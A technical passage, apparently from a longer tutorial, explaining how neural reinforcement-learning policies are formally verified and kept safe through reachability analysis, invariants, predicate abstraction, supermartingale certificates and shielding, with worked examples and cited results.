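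Approximate methods find most of the region in far less time. Coverage is the share of the true region that the map includes, and error is the share of the map outside the true region. In the example, a map from 24.2 to 26 cm has 90% coverage and no error. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods for mapping the inputs that make the networks in VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system, output one particular advisory.

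| Method | Time | Pieces in the map | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 6,352 s | 131 | 100% | 0% |
| PREMAP | 12.8 s | 15 | 90.8% | 0% |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 s | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% |
| RF-ProVe | 0.3 s | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% |

PREMAP proves that every input in its map belongs there, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe give statistical guarantees. Most of the speedup over exact enumeration comes from accepting incomplete coverage, since PREMAP allows no errors and is still about 500 times as fast. Allowing errors helps more on harder tasks. On Dubins rejoin, where the target was 90% coverage, PREMAP reached 78.7% in 656 seconds with 1,002 pieces, while RF-ProVe reached 90.1% in 66 seconds with 136 pieces and an error of 0.3%.

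RF-ProVe works in three steps:

1. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and labels each one by whether it belongs to the region.
2. It trains many small decision trees on these labels. Each tree divides the input set into boxes, and the program keeps the boxes that contain only inputs from the region.
3. It tests each remaining box on n new random inputs and discards the box if any of them lies outside the region.

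The number of new inputs follows from the same argument as the upper bound from clean test runs. If δ is the permitted chance of keeping a box of which less than a share R belongs to the region, then

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 1,380 inputs per box. As with the separate estimates for many starting tiles, the 0.1% applies to each box, not to the whole map. Boxes that contain enough training inputs skip the test. Their guarantee is weaker because the trees' boundaries are based on those same inputs.

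A map that covers 90.5% of the region where a policy fails omits the other 9.5%, so inputs outside the map are not necessarily safe. This gap matters little for finding where the agent needs more training, but a great deal for building a shield from the map. Mapping the safe region instead avoids the problem if the method is sound, because the designer then treats the missing safe inputs as dangerous.

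### The violation rate

The violation rate measures safety as the share of the input set on which the network makes a forbidden decision. In the example with a turning score of 4, the network fails on 2 of the 20 centimetres, so the rate is 10%.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, used verification to compare three ways of training a simulated robot to navigate without a map. They checked five properties that describe sensible reactions to nearby obstacles, such as going straight or turning right when an obstacle is close on the left. One group of policies was trained only in a difficult environment. The other two groups started in easier environments, and in one of them, part of the network was also frozen after each stage to preserve what it had learned.

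| Training method | Average violation rate | Collision rate compared with the first method |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult environment only | 10.44% | – |
| Easier environments first | 9.42% | 0.8 points higher |
| Easier environments first, with freezing | 6.86% | 10.1 points lower |

The method with the lowest violation rate also had the fewest collisions. However, starting in easier environments without freezing lowered the violation rate slightly but did not reduce collisions.

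The two measures can differ because the violation rate gives every input in the set equal weight, while a robot visits some situations far more often than others. The rate is therefore not, in general, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, although *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one. If the sensor in the example almost always read 25 cm, the robot would almost always go forward, despite a violation rate of 10%.

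### Properties that nobody wrote down

Pore and colleagues studied a simulated surgical robot that grips the fat covering a kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. Eleven properties forbade movements beyond the limits of a safe workspace, such as towards the spine. Their program repeatedly halved the input ranges and used interval bounds to decide whether a property held on each piece.

They trained some policies with a penalty for breaking all eleven properties, some with a penalty for only a few of them, and some with no safety penalty. Averaging their figures by group gives:

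| Properties in training | Violation rate on those properties | Violation rate on the others |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 3.1% | – |
| The first three | 0% | 20.0% |
| The next three | 4.8% | 25.2% |
| The last five | 0.3% | 27.7% |
| None | – | 27.0% |

The policies mostly met the properties they had trained on and violated the others much more often. Pore and colleagues report no violations of the trained properties, but their detailed results include two exceptions, of 14.3% and 1.6%.

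Training on some properties increased violations of others. The policy trained on the first three violated one of the remaining limits on 100% of the input set, compared with 29.8% for the policy with no safety penalty. Pore and colleagues suggest that the robot may compensate for staying within one limit by crossing another, but they did not establish the cause.

If the verification had covered only the first three properties, that policy would have scored perfectly. A designer can't avoid this just by adding a few more properties, because writing them requires detailed knowledge of the robot and its surroundings. According to Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, earlier work used only three to five properties per task.

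Their own experiments with a navigation robot show that such a short list can be misleading. Some policies were trained with a penalty for violating five hand-written properties, and others with a simple penalty for collisions. Formal verification found fewer violations of the five properties in the first group. In an unfamiliar environment, however, the first group had an average collision cost of 84.9, compared with 2.4 for the second. Collisions did not end the episode, so a robot stuck against an obstacle may account for much of the difference.

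As a remedy, Marzari and colleagues generate properties during training. Whenever the robot collides, their program draws a small box around the preceding state and forbids the action the robot took there. It merges similar boxes and penalises the policy according to its estimated violation rate on them. Policies trained this way had an average collision cost of 1.8 in the unfamiliar environment. The list of properties is still incomplete, because a type of accident that never happens in training produces none.

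### Inputs that can't occur, and inputs left out

The input set is usually a box with one range per sensor, which may include combinations of readings that no real obstacle could produce. A network proven safe throughout the box is also safe for the readings in it that can occur, but a violation found in the box may be a false alarm. Pore and colleagues recorded the states their safest policy visited in 1,000 episodes and found that it rarely entered those where it would violate a property. A designer can use such records to decide which counterexamples to investigate first, but one that never appeared in 1,000 episodes could still occur.

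Leaving out inputs that occur is more serious, because the proof doesn't apply to them. A simple safeguard is to check during operation whether the current readings are inside the verified box and switch to a cautious backup controller if they aren't. The check takes two comparisons per sensor.

Policies with memory are harder to verify because their decisions also depend on what they have stored. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that existing methods may include in their analysis memory contents that no sequence of observations could produce, and that nobody has a practical way to identify exactly which contents are possible.

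### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results. In double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0 instead of 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that the result also depends on the order of the operations, so the same network may produce slightly different scores on different hardware.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's claims. They developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

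They conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively. A conservative program rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so its ranges still contain the exact values. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, accounts for rounding in its bounds. The verifier must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which may calculate in a different order. This is easier if the proof leaves a wide margin. In the example, forward scores at most 5 and turning scores 6, so rounding errors of a billionth can't change the decision. Counterexamples are simpler to confirm, because the tester can run the deployed network on them.

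### Safe actions that lead to an accident

A policy can make only permitted decisions and still crash. Suppose the robot needs 8 cm to stop, but the property forbids going forward only when an obstacle is within 5 cm. At 6 cm the property permits the robot to go forward, and it then hits the obstacle whatever it does next. The robot could also obey the property and never reach the goal, for example by turning left and right in front of the obstacle forever.

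Verifying a property that accounts for how the robot moves can rule out the crash. If every permitted action in a set of safe states keeps the robot in that set, then a proof that the network chooses only permitted actions in those states also covers every later step. Proving that the actions keep the robot in the set requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, as does any proof about a whole run.

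## How is safety proved over a whole run?

A car driving towards a wall along a row of tiles can obey a safety rule at every step until it is too late to stop. On each turn, the policy lowers the speed by 1, keeps it the same or raises it by 1, and the car then moves as many tiles as its new speed. The rule forbids any move longer than the free space ahead. The car starts at rest with 12 free tiles ahead, and the policy accelerates for as long as the rule allows.

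| Turn | Speed | Free tiles before the move | Free tiles after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 or more | 2 | Crash |

The first four decisions all obey the rule, but the fourth makes a crash unavoidable. It leaves the car with two free tiles before the wall, and on turn 5 the car can only slow down to a speed of 3 tiles per turn.

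A car moving at speed v that brakes on every turn travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 tiles before it stops. With d free tiles ahead, it can stop in time only if v(v − 1)/2 ≤ d. After turn 3 the car needed 3 tiles and had 6, but after turn 4 it needed 6 and had 2, so it could no longer stop in time.

Closed-loop verification has to show that no run from the starting set ever enters a hazard:

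$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall t \ge 0:\ s_t \notin H, \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} \in F(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

Here S₀ is the set of starting states, H is the set of hazards, π is the policy, and F gives every next state that the model of the environment allows.

### Enclosing the states after each step

Reachability analysis starts with a box around S₀ and calculates a new box that contains every state possible one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new box. If none of the boxes touches a hazard, the policy is safe for the number of steps calculated. The boxes are usually larger than the true sets of states, and the excess can grow quickly.

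For example, a robot drives down a corridor with walls 2 m to either side of the centre line. Its offset from the line is x, and on each step the policy steers back by half the offset, so the new offset is x − x/2. The robot starts within 1 m of the line and gets closer on every step. A program that bounds x and the steering separately gets a range of −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for the steering. Adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5, because the program does not track that the robot steers left when it is on the right. After two steps, the computed range reaches 2.25 m and overlaps the walls. After ten steps, it reaches almost 58 m, while the true offset is at most 1 mm.

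Splitting the starting box into smaller pieces helps, but longer runs require many more pieces. Proving ten steps safe with this crude method takes 29 pieces, and proving twenty takes about 1,660. The number also grows with the number of dimensions, since cutting each side of a 12-dimensional box in half already gives 4,096 boxes.

A better remedy is to track how the steering depends on the offset, using linear bounds like those for a single network decision. If the network's output is always within 0.1 m of −x/2, the new offset is within 0.1 m of x/2, so the box shrinks from 1 m to 0.6 m in the first step. Because the new box lies inside the starting box, the robot can never leave the starting box, and two boxes are enough to prove safety for unlimited time. A later box rarely fits inside the starting box like this. Marzari and colleagues describe a method by Everett and colleagues (2021)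 that propagates linear bounds through the policy and the environment together, and they note that its excess still grows with the number of steps.

Bacci and Parker's *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to policies that choose actions at random. Their program groups similar states, calculates the lowest and highest probability of each action within a group, and follows the groups for k steps. This produces an interval model like those used for uncertain transition probabilities, and a model checker can use it to calculate the worst case.

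### Training a policy so that a proof exists

A policy that behaves well may still be very hard to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) therefore alternate between training the policy and proving its safety. They represent the environment as a ReLU network too, so k steps of the policy and the environment form one deep network, and α,β-CROWN can bound its output.

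Training goes through stages. In stage k, the program divides the starting set into small regions and calculates a box for each after k steps. If a box overlaps a hazard, the overlap adds to the training loss. For a hazard between a and b and a box between l and u, the loss is

$$\max(u - a,\ 0)\cdot\max(b - l,\ 0)$$

With a wall from 2 to 3 m and a box from 1.5 to 2.25 m, this is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Training reduces this value by moving the box off the wall, either because the robot keeps further away or because the bounds get tighter. When the boxes for step k are clear of hazards, or after a maximum number of attempts, the program moves on to step k + 1. It also lists regions that came close to a hazard at earlier steps and keeps training on them, because a change that helps at step 30 could invalidate the proof for step 12.

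Bounding fifty steps at once takes too much memory, so the program splits the run into stages and uses the box from each stage as the input for the next. For 20 steps of a lane-keeping task, splitting the run cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one region from 186 seconds to 25.

Sometimes no single policy can be proved safe from every starting region. The program then trains adjusted copies of the policy for the remaining regions, and the robot chooses a copy based on where it starts. On the hardest task, one policy was proved safe from 74.7% of the starting regions, and several together were proved safe from all of them.

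| Task | State dimensions | Steps proved safe | Best result among five other training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Flying a quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Flying a quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Flying a quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The other five methods did not train for provability, so the gap in the last two columns doesn't measure how much safer the policies were. Each time step for the quadrotors is 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover one second of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three, out of ten-second episodes.

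For the rest of the episode, the evidence comes from simulation. Wu and colleagues sampled 10 million starting states per task and found no violation in 500 steps. With no violations in that many samples, the share of dangerous starts is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. A short proof would be of little use without such tests. In the task with moving obstacles, the best of the other methods produced a policy that was proved safe for 13 steps but violated the safety limits from about a tenth of the starts. The provable policies mostly earned rewards similar to those of the other methods, except in lane keeping, where they averaged 214 and the others averaged up to 383.

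### Sets that a run never leaves

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every start, contains no hazard, and has no exit under the policy. Finding one proves safety for unlimited time without following any run. For the car, the set of states with v(v − 1)/2 ≤ d is a candidate. If the policy chooses a new speed w, the car has d − w free tiles afterwards, so it stays in the set if w(w − 1)/2 ≤ d − w, which simplifies to

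$$\frac{w(w+1)}{2} \le d$$

On turn 4, the car would have needed 10 tiles to stop from a speed of 4, but it had only 6. Stopping from a speed of 3 takes exactly 6. Braking satisfies the condition from every state in the set, so the car always has a safe choice. A step-wise verifier can check this condition for every state in the set.

Here the formula came from knowing how the car brakes. The property "the car has not crashed" is not inductive by itself, since a car at speed 4 with two free tiles has not crashed but is about to. k-induction can sometimes manage without a formula. It requires two checks:

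1. No run from the starting set reaches a hazard in its first k states.
2. Whenever k states in a row are free of hazards, the next one is too, even for runs that begin outside the starting set.

Suppose a car has a top speed of 5, and its policy picks the highest available speed w that satisfies w(w + 1)/2 ≤ d, or brakes if none does. The longest run of states that ends in a crash starts at speed 5 with d = 9 free tiles. The car slows to 4, 3 and then 2, and crashes on the next move, so the run has four crash-free states. The policy never enters the first of these from another state, so no run of five crash-free states leads to a crash. The second check therefore fails with k = 4 but succeeds with k = 5. A higher top speed would require a larger k.

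For a neural policy, each extra step adds another copy of the network to the solver's logical problem, and the cases for all the neurons multiply.

### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction avoids these chains of networks by grouping states and examining one decision at a time. A predicate is a simple condition on the state, such as "tile ≥ 9", and states that satisfy the same predicates form one group. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this method to neural policies. The program adds an arrow from group A to group B if the network's chosen action in at least one state in A can lead to B. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to a hazard, the policy is safe for runs of any length, and the groups reachable from the start form an inductive invariant.

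For example, a robot moves along a corridor with tiles 0 to 9 and lava on tile 9. It starts on tile 0, 1 or 2. Its network moves it right on tiles 0 to 4 and left on tiles 5 to 7. On tile 8, which the robot never visited in training, the network moves it right, into the lava. The single predicate "tile ≥ 9" splits the tiles into two groups, and tile 8 creates an arrow from the safe group to the lava. The counterexample from this arrow is spurious because the robot can't reach the lava from its starting tiles in one move.

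The program then works backwards. Moving right from tile 8 or higher ends in lava, so the program adds the predicate "tile ≥ 8". There are now three groups: tiles 0 to 7, tile 8 and tile 9. The network never moves right from tile 7, so no arrow leaves the first group, and the proof is complete. The fault on tile 8 is still there but can't cause an accident from these starting tiles.

In the 2022 version, a person had to supply the predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* lists this as a weakness, along with the need for the network's weights and a formal model of the task. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the search for predicates with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the kind of loop used for the corridor.

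Neural policies add a type of spurious counterexample that ordinary programs don't have. For example, a robot starts on tile 8 with a battery level of 10, where its policy moves it left. At level 2, the policy would move it right. Both states are in the same group, so the group has an arrow for the move right, which leads to the lava. That move is physically possible from the starting state, but the policy doesn't take it there. The verification program therefore adds a predicate that separates the two states, such as "battery > 2", and repeats the analysis.

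Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies for planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks without putting too many on the table. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some moves could fail, and the proofs had to hold no matter how often they failed. With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the program proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The proofs of safety took between 9 seconds and 11 hours 45 minutes. For eight blocks, the program needed 8 hours with the smallest network and didn't finish with the larger ones.

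They also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, and ran several of its algorithms, including one based on k-induction. None of the algorithms proved any policy safe, but on three of the six unsafe policies, at least one found a path to a hazard 10 to 100 times faster. Those paths were only two to four moves long, which suits a method that unrolls the policy step by step.

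*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with an upper limit on the hazard probability over unlimited time. A counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the program finds two paths of 3% each, one possible only from tile 1 and the other only from tile 2. Together they exceed the limit, but the risk from either tile is no more than 3%, so the program has to separate the two tiles. In the experiments, this method derived non-trivial bounds, while established probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the same problems.

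### A function that bounds the risk

A barrier function expresses an invariant by assigning a number to each state. The number is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every hazardous state, and the policy never raises it from 0 or below to above 0. For the car, B = v(v − 1)/2 − d is a barrier function if the policy obeys the condition on w and the car can stop in time from every starting state.

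If actions have random outcomes, some runs may reach a hazard under any policy, and the useful question is how many. A probabilistic certificate is a function V with three properties:

1. V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(s) ≥ 1 in every hazard.
3. In every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V(s).

Mathematicians call a random quantity with the third property a supermartingale. The probability of ever reaching a hazard from s₀ is then at most V(s₀). To see why, freeze each run at the moment it enters a hazard. The average of V over all runs never rises, so after t steps it is still at most V(s₀). The runs that have reached a hazard contribute at least 1 each to this average, and the others contribute at least 0, which gives

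$$P(\text{hazard within } t \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(s_t)] \;\le\; V(s_0)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so the bound holds for unlimited time. If V(s₀) = 0.01, at most 1% of runs ever reach a hazard.

Take a robot n tiles from a lava edge on an endless plain. On each step it moves one tile away with probability 0.9 and one tile closer with probability 0.1. The function V(n) = (1/9)ⁿ is 1 at the edge, and its expected value after one step is

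$$0.9\left(\tfrac19\right)^{n+1} + 0.1\left(\tfrac19\right)^{n-1} = (0.1 + 0.9)\left(\tfrac19\right)^{n} = V(n)$$

The risk is therefore at most 1.2% for a robot that starts two tiles away and at most 0.14% for one that starts three tiles away. A program that lists states one by one would never finish, because the plain is infinite. The function (1/2)ⁿ also satisfies all three conditions, but it gives a looser bound of 12.5% from three tiles away. So a high starting value may mean that the policy is dangerous or that the certificate is poor.

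The best possible certificate is the hazard probability itself. It satisfies the linear equations that model checkers solve, so it meets the third condition with equality. It is also a value function, the expected return for an agent that receives a reward of 1 on entering a hazard. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) takes its title from this connection. But a value estimate from training satisfies the conditions only approximately, so it proves nothing until a program has checked it.

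The three conditions limit the risk but don't show that the robot reaches its goal. A reach-avoid certificate also requires the expected value of V to fall by at least some fixed amount on each step outside the goal. Since V can't fall below 0, a run can't continue forever outside the goal. Other certificates cover requirements that never end, such as repeatedly returning to the charger. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy have worked on these, and *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) cites their work.

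### Learning a certificate and checking it

For a neural policy, hardly anyone can write down a suitable V by hand. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the leading alternative, in which V is itself a neural network and a program improves it in a loop:

1. Train V so that the conditions hold on a sample of states.
2. Check the conditions on the whole state space.
3. If the check fails somewhere, add the failing states to the sample and train again.

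*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, uses such a check for a policy and its certificate, V. The program divides the state space into cells and uses interval bounds to show that V is at most 1 throughout each cell that contains starting states. For a reach-avoid probability of 99%, V must be at least 100 on hazards. Dividing V by 100 gives an equivalent condition, with V at most 0.01 at the start and at least 1 on hazards.

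The condition on the expected value is harder to check because it involves the policy, the environment and V together. A common approach is to test one point per cell and bound how fast the quantities can change between those points. Suppose the expected drop in V is at least 0.02 at the centre of each cell and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Each test then covers points up to 0.004 from the centre. Covering a line of length 1 takes 125 cells, and a square with sides of length 1 takes 15,625. In 12 dimensions it would take about 10²⁵, which makes a uniform grid infeasible.

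The loop may also never end, either because no certificate exists for the chosen bound or because the network can't represent one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that, because of approximation errors, a learned certificate guarantees nothing until the check succeeds. It also describes a less demanding option, which treats the policy and certificate as a black box and derives a probabilistic guarantee from simulated runs. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates only move the verification problem to a new network. They add that there are no standard benchmarks for proofs over many steps, so published results for different methods are hard to compare.

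The theory can also contain errors. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan, who report that claims of almost-sure safety for one family of stochastic barrier functions do not hold.

### What has to be true of the environment

All of these proofs depend on the model F. For Wu and colleagues, F is a network with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons that approximates the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the real equations only if the approximation error is negligible or the boxes allow for it. Even a small modelling error can matter a lot. For example, the car at speed 3 with three free tiles stops exactly at the wall, but it needs six tiles if its brakes fail once.

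A model can treat such errors as disturbances, but only up to a stated size. In the corridor, the robot halves its offset on each step, so it stays within 2 m as long as no gust pushes it by more than 1 m per step. If gust sizes follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, and the robot will eventually hit a wall, so no certificate can give a small bound on the risk over unlimited time. The designer can instead let the expected value of V rise by a small amount c per step, which limits the risk over T steps to at most V(s₀) + cT. With V(s₀) = 0.001 and c = 0.00001, the risk over 900 steps is at most 1%.

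The proofs also assume that the policy receives the true state. A bounded sensor error can be treated as an extra disturbance. In the corridor, an error of 0.2 m in the measured offset changes the steering by 0.1 m, which is equivalent to a small gust. But when a camera system misses a pedestrian, the error has no such bound, and nobody has a formula for which images will cause a miss.

Finally, H has to include everything the designer wants the agent to avoid. In each of Wu and colleagues' obstacle tasks, the five obstacles have known positions, and the moving ones travel between known points at constant speed. The proof would not cover a sixth obstacle or any other hazard missing from H.

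If the environment changes after the proof, part of the proof may still hold, and *VeRecycle* addresses this case. The third condition on V concerns one step at a time, so a new patch of ice can invalidate it only in states where the ice affects the next step. Suppose V starts at 0.01 and was at least 0.2 in all of those states. Dividing V by 0.2 gives a certificate that treats those states as hazards too, so the robot has at most a 5% chance of reaching either one of them or an original hazard. This 5% bound replaces the old bound of 1% and holds however dangerous the ice is.

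### Learned models of the environment

If nobody can write down F, the agent can learn it from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and that the agents update the guarantees as they collect data. It sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

Small errors add up here too. If the learned model has at most a 0.1% chance of getting the next state wrong at each step, a real run of 200 steps has up to an 18% chance of differing from the modelled one. Even with a proof that the risk in the model is at most 1%, the real risk could be as high as 19%.

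The error is also likely to be largest where the agent has little data, and optimisation can lead the agent there. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier would have to mark that route as uncertified until the robot has more data. One stricter approach, safe policy improvement, keeps every model compatible with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. According to Delgrange, the established methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces.

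### Memory, attention and other agents

A recurrent policy stores information from one step to the next, so its memory is part of the state. If a network has 64 memory cells and the program divides each one's range in half, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations before counting the environment's states. Transformers take in a history that may grow with every step, so a proof for 50 steps may have to bound a network whose input keeps getting longer. Marzari and colleagues list both as open problems.

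With several agents, state-space explosion is a problem again. Marzari and colleagues suggest that, when each agent acts only on its own observations, a program can verify the agents separately and in parallel, but they leave open when this is enough to guarantee the team's safety. Separate proofs are not always enough. For example, two robots may each have a correct proof that they never enter an occupied tile, but still collide if they enter the same empty gap from opposite sides on the same turn.

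## Can safety be enforced while the agent learns and acts?

A closed-loop proof applies to a finished policy, so it can't prevent accidents during training. If the proof fails, the designer has no safe policy to deploy. A shield addresses both problems by blocking dangerous actions before the agent takes them. It works with any policy network, even an untrained one, but it usually requires a model of the environment and may block harmless actions.

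### How a shield chooses what to block

Koenighofer and colleagues describe how a program computes a shield by working backwards from the hazards. The program starts with the set of hazard states. It then adds every state in which every available action could lead into the set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the agent out of the set. The shield permits those actions and blocks the others.

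For example, the car that crashed into a wall in the previous section could change its speed by at most 1 per turn. At speed 4 with two free tiles, it can choose speed 3, 4 or 5, and all three end in a crash, so the program marks this state as unsafe in the first round. In the second round, it marks speed 5 with five free tiles, because even braking leads to speed 4 with one free tile. The car can still stop in the remaining states, where its speed v and the number of free tiles d satisfy v(v − 1)/2 ≤ d. On turn 4, when the car was at speed 3 with six free tiles, the shield would have blocked speed 4 and let the agent choose speed 2 or 3.

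A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-shields are easier to add to an existing algorithm, but the algorithm has to credit the reward to the action the car actually took. Otherwise, if the agent tries to accelerate towards the wall and reaches the goal because the shield brakes instead, it learns that accelerating was a good choice.

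Every policy that uses only permitted actions is safe in the model, so nobody has to verify the network. The guarantee depends on the shield and the model. If the model doesn't mark a state as dangerous, the shield won't keep the agent out of it. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the position of the goal, which makes it much smaller. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but note that real applications may need far more.

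### When some risk is unavoidable

An absolute shield treats chance as an opponent. If the car's brakes can fail on any turn, the opponent can make them fail every time, so the shield would never let the car start moving. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent can still keep the risk low afterwards. Let x_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a hazard from state s within h steps. The shield permits action a in state s if

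$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s') \le \varepsilon$$

where the designer chooses the threshold ε and the horizon h. In the two-route example, a threshold of 3% blocks the lava gap with its 5% risk, and a threshold of 5% permits it.

This rule doesn't limit the total risk to ε. Suppose the robot has to pass twenty such gaps, each with a safe detour. The shield with the 5% threshold allows the crossing at every gap, because the robot could take the detour at all later gaps. A robot that tries to cross all twenty gaps falls on 64% of trips. A shield could count the risks the agent has already taken, but Koenighofer and colleagues point out that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

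One experiment tested three shield thresholds on a simulated delivery drone, with a horizon of 20 steps and a 5% chance per step that wind would push the drone off course. Without a shield, the agent learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route between buildings. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it kept slightly further from the walls, learned faster and earned more reward. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around the buildings and earned less reward than with the other two thresholds.

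### Shields and sparse rewards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tested shields on six grid tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent could see only part of its surroundings. In Refuel and Obstacle, the agent had to get past hazards to a goal, although its movements were unreliable. In Avoid and Evade, it also had to keep clear of moving robots. In Intercept, it had to catch an opponent before it escaped, and in Rocks, it had to collect and deliver valuable rocks.

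Because the agent can't see its exact state, the program tracks the set of states that fit the agent's observations so far. The shield permits an action only if that action is safe in every one of those states. If the agent could be on either of two tiles, and one of them has lava to the north, the shield blocks the move north.

The program needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. To avoid hazards, the model must include every real transition, but it can also include some that never happen. Carr and colleagues used a stricter shield that also blocks dead ends, from which the agent can't be certain of reaching the goal. This shield requires the exact set of possible transitions, since an exit that exists only in the model could make a dead end look harmless. If the agent keeps trying all the permitted actions, it eventually reaches the goal, but there is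 no guaranteed limit on how long this takes.

Blocking dead ends can also help an agent find a rare reward. Suppose an agent needs ten moves to reach the goal, and at each move one of its three actions leads to a hazard or a dead end while the other two bring it closer. An agent that chooses at random reaches the goal in (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, of episodes. With a shield that blocks the bad action, it reaches the goal every time, so it has a reward to learn from in the first episode. In Obstacle, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps.

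Carr and colleagues trained agents with DQN, double DQN, PPO, a version of SAC, and REINFORCE. Their main results are for REINFORCE agents, trained for 5,000 episodes of at most 100 steps. Shielded agents generally learned faster and ended with higher returns, but DQN and double DQN struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

The benefit varied because a shield doesn't direct the agent towards the goal. In Evade, a random policy reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and only 8% with it. The shield hardly improved the trained agent there because it often left all actions available and many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway.

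Much of the difficulty came from the agent seeing only part of the state. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the whole state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Giving the agent the list of possible states also helped, though less than the shield did. A dense reward sped up early learning, but it could lower the final return and seemed to encourage risky exploration in unshielded agents.

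### Taking the shield away

An agent that has never met a hazard may not have learned to avoid it. A pre-shielded agent never takes a blocked action, so policy-gradient training does not directly lower that action's score. Suppose that on a tile beside the lava, training has raised the score of the safe move to 3, while the move into the lava keeps its initial score of 0. Once the shield is removed, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the fatal move a probability of e⁰/(e⁰ + e³), or 4.7%. An agent walking past ten such tiles would end up in the lava on 38% of trips.

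Carr and colleagues tested this by training REINFORCE agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then removing it. They either switched it off at once or phased it out by applying it at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The counts below are violations out of 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation possible per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
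|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The results only partly support the abstract's description of the agents as remaining safe after the initial shielded training, and only when the shield was removed gradually. After sudden removal, the agents had violations in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. After training, they had violations in 10% of episodes, about half the rate of agents that never had a shield.

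Gradual removal probably works better because the agent makes its first mistakes when it already knows how to reach the goal. As the earlier value calculations showed, an agent learns nothing from a fall until it expects a reward that it could lose. If the shield is still active on most steps, a failed episode also tends to contain only one bad action, so the agent can more easily learn the cause. But some of these tasks also gave rewards for events other than reaching the goal. In Obstacle, for example, a crash brought a large negative reward, so the agents may have learned more from a few accidents than they would have with a reward of 0.

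### Shielding only where the network may fail

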